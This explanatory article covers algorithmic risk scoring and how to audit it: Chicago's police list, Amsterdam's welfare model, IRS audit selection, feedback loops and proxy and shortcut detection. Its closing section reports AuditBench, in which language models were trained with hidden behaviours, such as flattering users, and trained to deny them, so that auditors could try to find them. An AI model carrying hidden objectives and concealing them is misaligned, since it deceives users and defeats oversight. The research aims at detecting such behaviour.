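
| Outcome | Listed people relative to similar unlisted people | Clearly different from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Police recorded at least one contact | 1.48 | Yes |

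The list had no detectable effect on anyone's risk of being shot or killed. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because only three of the 426 people on the list were killed that year. Those three made up less than 1% of the city's 405 homicide victims. Listed people were about 233 times as likely to be killed as residents with no criminal record, but more than 99% of those on the list were not killed.

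After the list appeared, homicides citywide fell by about four a month. But the researchers found a similar drop when they reran the analysis with false starting dates up to six months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

### How the list became a source of suspects

The rise in arrests for shootings is based on nine listed people who were arrested, compared with five in the matched group. Accounting only for sampling error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would look striking by chance.

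If the rise was real, it has several possible causes. The police department said that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues find this more likely than the list provoking people into violence, but they could not settle the matter from the dates of the shootings because they had dates for only five of the nine arrests. More frequent contact with police did not explain the arrests. Headquarters may also have picked people it already had intelligence on, who might have been arrested anyway. The researchers could not see that intelligence, so they could not match for it.

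The department's explanation describes a change in the score's purpose. Detectives were now getting names from a model built to find people in danger, although nobody had tested whether it could identify shooters. The model did not separate people at risk from people who were a threat, and the two groups presumably need different treatment.

Using the list this way would also make it look more accurate. If detectives check listed people first, they will solve a larger share of the shootings that listed people commit than of those that others commit. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" included being arrested, part of that 29% could have resulted from police using the list.

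Later versions made the double purpose official by predicting whether someone would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. There were six versions, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By version 5 the model had replaced co-arrests with a person's own record, including times shot, age at latest arrest, and arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, along with gang affiliation. This moved the model toward evidence of conduct, but an arrest raised the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person.

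The number of people with scores also grew, reaching 399,412 by July 2018. These were all the people arrested in the four years before the calculation. The program was meant partly to protect likely victims, but it left out many people who had been shot. Those who had never been arrested got no score because the department had no identification number for victims.

The department used the scores to refer people to social services and as one possible criterion for a program of tougher prosecution. Starting in March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received them. One district intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, but the department's data confirmed gang membership for only 16.3% of them.

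When RAND published its evaluation of version 1 of the model, the department replied that it was already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The scores did not change from August 2016 until January 2019, so a person could keep a high score for years without another arrest. The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019, shortly after its federal funding ended. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended deleting the scores from police databases and making sure other agencies could no longer see them.

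### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tested its model far more carefully. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model and ran tests for them on real data. The Pulitzer Center also carries MIT Technology Review's story, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

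A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was to take over this first step, and the city hoped it would reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score.

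The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labeled more than half of the people investigated "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share wrongly flagged among only those applicants who did not need investigating. The table gives one set of results for the original model.

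| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is better. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, making one measure equal between the groups will generally make another less equal. The data cannot show how much of the difference came from the applications and how much from the staff who judged them.

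The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then examined its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

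To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whom staff had judged worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the others they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so features that stood in for nationality became less useful for predicting the label. In tests the gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision widened, and so did the difference in false alarm rates between parents and other applicants, a difference the city had not examined.

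### The live test and the decision to stop

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

The model flagged too many people because half the people in its training data deserved investigation, so it expected too many cases in a population where few did. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part. Suppose there were 1,600 applicants, half of them women, and the model wrongly flagged 160. A gap of 22% would then mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

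Accounts of the pilot also differ on what it could measure. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a person was to review every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, says an enforcement officer checked the model's label before a full investigation began. If officers checked only flagged applications, the pilot gave good evidence about the model's precision but poor evidence about what it missed.

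The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

A council of welfare recipients and advocates had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was less satisfied with the outcome, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Both have a point, since stopping the experiment spared applicants a model that had not proved better than the staff but did nothing to protect them from the staff's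 errors.

### What random tax audits revealed

Unlike Chicago and Amsterdam, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checked a large set of people at random. Each year its National Research Program selects roughly 14,000 tax returns, with some kinds more likely to be drawn than others, and examines each almost line by line. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used 71,878 of these audits to study how the agency chooses which other returns to audit.

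The researchers also had records of about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods, using two methods that err in opposite directions to get a range. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The gap remained among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so greater underreporting did not explain it.

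This was largely because the agency's main program for selecting EITC claimants looked for wrongly claimed credits. A return can also be wrong because it leaves out income, and that can cost the government more. Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited claimants, whose errors they knew, as a small population and asked whom the agency would have picked under different targets at the actual audit rate of 1.45%.

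| How the agency picks claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

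The rows with true errors are benchmarks, since no agency knows the errors before an audit. A model that predicted total underreporting would have reversed the racial gap and found about 70% more underreported tax per audit than one that predicted credit errors. The two models used the same kinds of information about the same people and differed only in what they predicted.

The choice of target affects which kinds of mistakes are flagged. Credit errors often involve the rules about a child's family relationship to the claimant and where the child lives. About 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependent. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black claimants contribute to this gap, because a person who lives with a partner generally can't claim the partner's child unless they are married. The largest total errors came mostly from people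 who had hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately non-Black.

Choosing the wrong target was only part of the problem. The racial gap in practice was wider than even a perfect search for credit errors would have produced, and poor data probably caused part of the excess. The agency uses birth records to check whether a child belongs on a return. Those records lacked the father's name more often when the taxpayer was Black, so an incomplete record could make a return look suspicious.

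A related choice is whether to predict that a return has an error or how large the error is. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the algorithmic part of IRS audit selection was historically a classifier that predicted misreporting. Such a classifier can rank a person who almost certainly owes $300 above one who may owe $30,000.

If the target changed, claimants with substantial business income would make up 93% of those selected for audit, up from 3%. Auditing one of them costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers found that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with few experienced auditors might still have to do fewer audits. Their simulated models only approximate the real ones, whose details the IRS keeps confidential.

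### What the tax agency changed

In a letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) said that internal work had confirmed the general finding, and he promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. The agency had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two new ways to select claimants.

According to an advisory subcommittee's letter published by the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024), the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from each stream of returns. Many EITC claimants file early, and those who file late look quite different, so a fixed quota could take too many weak cases from one stream. The IRS now picks the most productive cases as they arrive.

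*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a May 2025 follow-up by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had cut its EITC audits and tested the two new models but had no results yet. The IRS agreed with TIGTA to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year and to keep a log of changes. Cutting EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap even if the selection among claimants stays the same, so the IRS will need to report the effect of fewer audits separately from the effect of any change in selection.

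### How flags produce the next seeds

If an agency adds the results of its investigations to its training data, as Rotterdam did, its current flags determine its next seed list. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may have done something similar. When a taxpayer does not answer a letter about an audit, the IRS usually disallows the claim and records the case as a success. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that the division that runs these audits uses past results to plan new ones. The division could therefore select people who tend not to reply, for instance because they move often, instead of people who have broken a rule.

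Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran the police department's records through a published algorithm that predicts where crime will happen. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few neighborhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back to them. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would uncover extra crime there, the predictions became even more concentrated. The simulation was about places, but the same mechanism applies to lists of people.

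A small example shows how a loop preserves or enlarges an early imbalance. Two districts, A and B, have equal populations, and 20% of checks in each find a violation. The agency starts with 60 known cases from A and 40 from B, and makes 100 checks a year. The table gives A's share of all recorded cases, ignoring chance variation.

| Time | Checks divided in proportion to past cases | All checks in the district with more past cases | Proportional checks with a correction |
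|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 year | 60% | 67% | 59% |
| After 5 years | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| After 10 years | 60% | 87% | 55% |

With proportional checks, the agency finds 12 cases in A and 8 in B each year. The original imbalance persists, and each year's results seem to confirm it. If the agency sends every check to the higher-ranked district, it finds 20 cases a year in A and none in B. After ten years it has 260 cases from A and 40 from B. The record would look the same if violations were twice as common in B, because nobody checked there during those ten years.

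*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models the loop as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each district. The police draw a ball, patrol that district and, if they find a crime, put the ball back with another of the same color. The paper proves that a district with even a slightly higher crime rate will eventually receive nearly all the patrols. Crimes that residents report can weaken the effect but do not remove it.

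Their correction gives less weight to discoveries in places where the police were already likely to be. With two districts, the agency adds a case from A to its records with a probability equal to the share of checks that went to B, and a case from B with a probability equal to the share that went to A. In the first year of the example, it keeps 40% of the 12 cases from A and 60% of the eight from B, which is 4.8 on average from each. The new data are balanced, as they should be, and the old imbalance slowly matters less.

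This resembles the weights used to correct biased seed lists, except that the agency can know the probabilities instead of guessing them, because it decides where to send its checks. But the correction needs some checks in every district. In the column where A gets all the checks, adjusting A's cases provides no information about B. A strict threshold causes the same problem for individuals, because people who score below it are never checked.

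### Why random checks are valuable and rare

Random checks solve this problem because they include people the model would never flag, so they can reveal what it misses. Researchers can also use them to test rules that nobody has tried. Elzayn and colleagues could compare several ways of selecting taxpayers because they knew the results for people each rule would and would not have picked. Ordinary audits could not have supported that comparison because they cover almost only people the existing rules selected.

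Random checks can show whether flags are right, but not whether acting on them does any good. To measure that, an agency has to choose at random which people with similar scores to act on, as RAND would have liked to do in Chicago. A tax office mainly needs to know whether its flags are right, but a program meant to prevent shootings needs both kinds of evidence, because even a perfect list of future victims is no use if the police have no effective way to help them.

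Cost is the most obvious reason why agencies seldom check at random. Research audits are so thorough that they made up only about 2% of the audits of 2014 tax returns. They also burden people whom nobody suspects, and they find less than targeted audits do, so the agency forgoes money it could have recovered. The results may also show that its current method is poor. The IRS has a reason to continue because federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which in effect forces it to run a minimum number of random audits of EITC claimants.

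*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), based on a collaboration with the IRS, develops a method that selects each batch of audits both to recover money and to produce unbiased estimates of noncompliance in the whole population. The method recovers about as much money as comparable methods, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. An agency can adjust how much accuracy it gives up for revenue.

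A small random sample is more useful when the base rate is high. If 20% of people have broken a rule, 100 random checks will find about 20 of them and estimate the rate to within about eight percentage points. If a hidden group is as rare as couriers, 100 random checks will almost certainly find none. Also, no check comparable to a line-by-line audit can reveal whether a stranger carries messages or will shoot someone next year.

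## Tests that separate association from conduct

A random check can show that a flagged person did nothing wrong, but not why the model flagged them. To find out why, an auditor has to compare people or records that match in conduct but differ in their ties to suspects, or the other way round.

### Sorting people into four groups

The simplest comparison sorts people by whether they have ties to a known suspect and whether they did anything that bears on the suspected wrong. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that the model flags. The figures in the table are invented. The first column of rates is the main example, and the other two show what different models might produce.

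| Group | Model driven by ties | Model driven by conduct | Model that requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and ties | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ties only | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Conduct only | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the main example, ties raise the flag rate by 70 percentage points among people with suspicious conduct (from 10% to 80%) and by 59 points among people without it (from 1% to 60%). Conduct raises the rate by only 20 points among people with ties and 9 points among people without them. The model responds far more to ties than to conduct. But an agency could truthfully say that suspicious conduct makes a person without ties ten times as likely to be flagged, so an auditor should publish all four rates and not just a ratio.

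The 60% flag rate among people with ties but no suspicious conduct shows that ties are enough to get someone flagged. The other groups' rates don't show this. All three models flag 80% of the people with both and 1% of the people with neither, so those rates don't distinguish the models. A low rate among people with suspicious conduct but no ties is ambiguous, because a model that requires both would also produce it.

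The usual test with hidden seeds would miss this. Suppose a population of 100,000 has 100 people with both conduct and ties, 2,000 with ties only, 100 with conduct only and 97,800 with neither. The model driven by ties flags 80, 1,200, 10 and 978 people from these groups, respectively. If investigators found their seeds by following contacts, nearly all the seeds have both conduct and ties, so the model recovers about 80% of the hidden ones. But 1,200 of the 2,268 people it flags, more than half, have ties only.

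To make this comparison, an auditor needs a record of whom the system flagged and independent information about conduct, but not the model. The sample can be small. With 100 people who have only ties, a measured rate of 60% is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

An agency may object that some of these people are offenders who haven't been caught. The auditor can calculate how many hidden offenders it would take to explain the flag rate. If the model flags 80% of the hidden offenders in the group and 1% of the others, a flag rate of 60% would require about three-quarters of the group to be hidden offenders, which is hard to believe of a suspect's relatives, lawyers and neighbors.

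The definition of conduct is a more serious weakness. If the agency counts frequent phone changes as suspicious, many of a suspect's relatives move from "ties only" to "conduct and ties", and the model looks better even though it hasn't changed. The auditor should therefore settle the definitions before seeing any scores.

The published audits of the welfare models in Rotterdam, Sweden and France did not sort people this way, and the comparison is still a proposal for police and intelligence systems. If his denial is true, the journalist Ahmad Zaidan, who appears in the NSA's slides, belongs to the group with ties only, but one case can't establish a rate.

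### Editing one fact in a record

An auditor cannot tell from the four rates which feature led to a flag. A reporter who covers militants has contacts among them and travels where they travel. To separate the two, the auditor can delete the contacts from the reporter's record, leave the trips, and score the record again. If the score drops sharply, the contacts led to the flag. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model made this kind of edit on a real system.

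In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combine both steps for text classifiers. They first look at texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label contradicts it, much like people who have the association but not the conduct. The classifier may be relying on the cue if it gives these texts the label the cue suggests more often than it gives that label to texts without the cue. They then have a language model rewrite the texts to remove the cue but keep the meaning, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

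The second step matters because a model may not use every pattern in its training data. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with pairs whose sentences contradict each other. Ravuru and Srivastava tested cues from this collection on two models trained on it, BERT and RoBERTa. Editing confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. An auditor who examined only the training data would have missed this difference.

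Editing a person's record can give misleading results if other features still reflect the original data. After deleting a phone call to a suspect, the auditor has to recompute every feature that depends on the call, such as a count of suspects within two hops. Some edits also create people who could hardly exist, as happened in Rotterdam, and a model's response to them is weak evidence about real cases.

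### Changing the features, the seeds or the comparison

Four other tests show what a model's apparent success depends on. The first three require training new models or comparing the model with a simpler one, and the last requires a way to submit a seed list.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Result that points to association | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on conduct features only, then on association features only | Training data and code | Association features do almost as well as all features | Research on payment fraud |
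| Hold out a whole network or region | The origin of each seed, and the ability to retrain | The model finds few of the members it has not seen | Research datasets of Twitter bots |
| Compare with a ranking by contacts or demographics | Scores, and the same facts about everyone | The simple ranking picks mostly the same people | Gene networks |
| Submit innocent people from the same milieu as seeds | A way to enter a seed list and see the result | The system returns mostly the same people as before | Facebook's advertising tool |

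Only the last row involves a system in everyday use, and its researchers studied gender, age and race, not guilt. As far as the published evidence shows, all four tests are still only proposals for systems that search for suspects.

Retraining is the most direct of the four tests, but overlapping features can make its results ambiguous. Suppose a model with all its features finds 80% of the members in a test set. If association features alone find 76% and conduct features alone find 30%, most of the model's success comes from association. If each set alone finds 75%, they contain much the same information, and the test doesn't show which of them the agency's model uses. Features can also be put in the wrong set. Travel might be counted as conduct, for example, when trips to a particular town may mainly identify people who have family there. And if investigators found the members in the test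 set by following contacts, the test will overstate how well association features work.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that ordinary test data often share the training data's misleading patterns. To address this, the auditor holds out a whole group of seeds rather than a random few. The auditor groups the seeds by network, district or investigation, trains the model on all but one group and counts how many of the hidden seeds it finds, then repeats this for each group.

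A large drop suggests that the model had learned to recognize particular circles of people, though couriers in another region may really work differently. A small drop is also inconclusive, because the model may rely on a shortcut that works for every network. The NSA's analysts added only seeds with "interesting" travel, so any group held out from those seeds would have passed the same filter as the rest. If all seven of the original entries came from one network, nobody could run the test until the agency had found couriers elsewhere.

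As a baseline, the auditor ranks everyone by number of contacts, or by a simple model that uses only facts such as age and district. In genetics, the number of links alone explained much of the apparent success of more complex methods. The auditor should compare the baseline's accuracy with the classifier's and also check how many names the tops of the two lists share, because two rankings can find the same number of seeds while listing quite different people.

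A related test shuffles the links, as Gillis and Pavlidis did, while keeping the number of links each person has. *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage* did this with models that predict which drugs treat which diseases, shuffling the known treatments and retraining the models. On the rank-based average that the NSA's analysts also used, one model fell from 0.27 to 0.02 and two others fell from about 0.2 to 0.02, so these models were not relying on the number of links alone. A similar drop in a search for suspects would show that the model uses whom people know as well as how many people they know. Whom someone knows is still association, so a model can beat a count of contacts without using any evidence of conduct.

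In the substitute-seed test, the auditor replaces the suspects on the seed list with innocent people of similar age, work and home district. If the system returns mostly the same names, the suspects' guilt contributed little to the original result. Short seed lists produce unstable results, so the auditor also needs to measure how much the output changes when one group of real suspects replaces another.

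Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top-500 lists produced from two halves of the real seed list have 300 names in common. If a list seeded with innocent neighbors of the suspects shares 280 names with the real list, and one seeded with innocent people from elsewhere shares ten, the system is mainly finding the suspects' milieu. This result would be less damaging if the neighbors also engaged in the relevant conduct, for example because some of them were uncaught couriers.

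### Searching for proxies inside a model

Someone with access to a model's code can look for the exact part that stands in for a sensitive trait. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require such a part to be strongly associated with the trait and to influence the model's output. The first condition alone would flag almost any model, because features are often correlated with race or religion in ways that never affect a decision.

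They illustrate this with a retailer that guesses which customers are pregnant from what they buy. To hide this, the retailer also sends baby advertisements to customers who are not pregnant but rarely look at advertisements. Who receives the advertisements is now unrelated to pregnancy, so someone who saw only the output would find nothing wrong. But one step inside the program still predicts pregnancy and affects the result.

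Let $P$ be the value that one part of the model computes, and let $Z$ be the trait. Datta and colleagues measure association by

$$\text{association}(P,Z) = 1-\frac{H(P\mid Z)+H(Z\mid P)}{H(P,Z)}$$

Here $H(P\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left about $P$ when $Z$ is known, and $H(P,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. It counts the remaining uncertainty in both directions so that it picks out only the relevant part of a feature. If only the last digit of a postal code predicted race, a step that used that digit would count as a proxy, but the whole code would not.

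The influence of $P$ is the probability that the model's output changes when $P$'s value for one person is replaced with its value for another person drawn at random. A program computes both numbers for every part of a model and lists the parts that exceed two thresholds. It works on linear models, decision trees and random forests. The NSA used a random forest.

In one experiment, researchers trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records to predict whether people had high incomes. They left out marital status, but their program for detecting proxies found that the model was using relationship status as a proxy for it. When they removed that feature too and retrained, the model used a new, weaker proxy that combined age, sex and investment losses. So a model retrained without its association features may reconstruct them from the remaining ones. To test the program, the researchers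 inserted a model that predicted students' drinking into one that predicted their grades. The program detected the inserted model in every position they tried.

The program only lists proxies, and a person has to decide which are acceptable. In the original model of students' grades, short study time was a proxy for drinking, but the researchers considered it a fair input because studying is relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for credit card advertising in which the number of children was a proxy for health. If $Z$ is having ties to a known suspect, the program might list frequent phone changes as a proxy, and the auditor would have to decide whether those changes are also evidence of conduct.

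To run the search, an auditor needs the model, representative records and data on the trait itself, which agencies often do not collect. The search also relies on the operator not trying to evade it. It can miss many small proxies that matter only in combination, which is a serious gap for a forest of hundreds of trees.

### Race and Chicago's list

For linear models, which add up weighted features, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a fast way to search all such combinations. If the model's score is $\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_nX_n$, they consider every component

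$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_n\beta_nX_n,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1$$

An $\alpha_i$ of 0 leaves a feature out, 1 includes it fully, and values in between include part of it. Association is the square of the correlation between $P$ and the trait. Influence is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of the score. The search looks for the most influential component whose association is above a chosen threshold. It took less than a second on their data. A faster, approximate version never misses a proxy but sometimes flags a component that isn't one.

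The researchers applied the method to the Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List, using records of 290,085 Black and white people. The version they studied had eight inputs, including gang membership. They did not have access to the model, so they trained a linear model to imitate its scores. The linear model explained about 80% of the variation in those scores.

The proxies for race were weak. Among components with an association of at least 0.03, the most influential had 11% as much variance as the whole score. At a threshold of 0.05, the most influential one the search found had under 1%. Much of the remaining link with race came from gang membership. When the researchers treated that feature as justified, because it plausibly contributes to violence, no other component had an association above 0.033. They concluded that the results were consistent with a nondiscriminatory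 model.

That conclusion has limits. The imitation did not explain a fifth of the variation, which could contain a proxy. Everyone with a score had been arrested, so the comparison cannot detect bias in whom police arrest. Gang membership is itself largely evidence of association, and whether it deserves an exemption depends on how police decide who belongs to a gang, which the search does not examine.

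The researchers found a strong proxy in their second dataset. They trained a model to predict rates of violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 census and police variables, after removing those that recorded race directly. One component of the model combined 58 of the variables and had an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial makeup, compared with 0.73 for the best single variable. The component's variance was 34% as large as that of the whole prediction. An auditor who checked the variables one at a time would have underestimated the problem, and removing any one of them would have made little difference.

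### Testing whether the seeds are a random sample

The tests so far examine the model, but the bias may begin with the seed list. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* offers a statistical test of whether every member had the same chance of being on it. If so, the seeds should have the same mix of features as members in general. Nobody knows who all the members are, so the test estimates that group and then compares the seeds with it:

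1. Train a model to tell the seeds from everyone else.
2. Add the highest-scoring unlabeled people to the seeds until the group is as large as the base rate implies.
3. Draw 300 artificial seed lists at random from this group.
4. Measure how much each artificial list differs from the group, and do the same for the real list.
5. If fewer than 5% of the artificial lists differ as much as the real one, conclude that the real seeds are not a random sample.

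The researchers tried four ways of measuring the difference between the two groups. The one they recommend measures the difference on each feature separately and adds the results. On seven real datasets with artificially chosen seeds, its false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%. Its ability to detect bias varied widely. When the chance of being labeled depended moderately on a single feature, it detected the bias in 24% of trials on one dataset and in all trials on another.

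Step 2 is a bigger problem for hidden groups, because the auditor has to know the base rate and the model has to recognize members well. The researchers found that overestimating the base rate often led to false alarms, because it brings non-members into the estimated group. A model that recognizes members poorly also brings in non-members, even if the base rate is right.

Suppose again that group A has 10,000 people and group B has 90,000, that 1% of each are members, and that group is the only feature. Investigators find 100 of the 1,000 members at random, and by chance 12 come from A and 88 from B. People in A have a slightly higher listing rate, so the model ranks all of them above everyone in B. Step 2 adds 900 people, all from A. The estimated group is then 91% A, while the seeds are 12% A, so the test indicates bias even though the list was drawn at random.

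With the biased list of 20 seeds from A and 18 from B, the test would correctly detect bias but get its direction wrong. The estimated group would be 98% A, so investigators would seem to have neglected A when they had actually concentrated on it. For suspects, the investigators' records of how they found each seed are probably better evidence than this test.

### Whether explanation tools find planted shortcuts

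An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it by editing records. But many shortcuts are unexpected, so software companies and researchers have developed tools that are supposed to reveal what a model relies on. Researchers check these tools by planting a shortcut in a model and seeing whether someone using the tool can find it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays and pictures of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the models learned to use it. They then tried three kinds of tools. One highlights the parts of a picture that affected the result, another measures the model's response to a concept the user chooses, and the third lists the training pictures that most influenced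 a prediction.

The first two could confirm that a model used a visible tag if the user already suspected it. None of the three reliably revealed a shortcut that the user didn't know about, and even users who knew about the blur had trouble detecting it. The highlighting tools also pointed to the tag in models that did not rely on it, so an auditor using them might wrongly conclude that a model relied on a feature that had no effect.

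The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend various models for use. Participants rated each one from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings for models with a planted shortcut, for which a lower rating is better.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
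|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the picture | 3 | 3 |
| Response to chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The tools made people somewhat more cautious, but the only people who rejected the faulty models were those who had the concept tool and knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in response that some explanation tools may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare different types of tools on this task.

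More recent methods do better by using a language model to suggest possible shortcuts. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, isolated the parts of recordings that had determined a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe them in words, and used a language model to extract recurring concepts. This reliably exposed planted shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. A person still has to identify which of the concepts are shortcuts.

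Ravuru and Srivastava's method also begins without a list of suspected cues. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns as short computer rules, which researchers can run on every text. In a test on movie reviews, the method found no cues that the model was exploiting. Correcting for the proposed patterns did not help either, so a finding of no exploited cues can be informative. An agency could use the same approach on its records, with a rule such as "changed phones twice and lives in the valley". Nobody has shown that it works there, and the rules could only use facts that the agency recorded.

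### Reading a model's internal activity

Some other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, examine a neural network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into thousands of features, which a language model then describes in words. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used these descriptions to remove features that seemed irrelevant to a task. This slightly raised accuracy on new kinds of data in two datasets, by 0.02 and 0.05 AUC. The method also helped find faults in datasets. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting misleading patterns as a significant challenge for current tools, which often find nothing when the data differ from those used in training.

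Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring one country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
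|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a tool meant to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The best tools needed only the model's output. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly to hide their behavior. In one case, the investigator discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, up from one without it, and in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams of human auditors found a planted objective.

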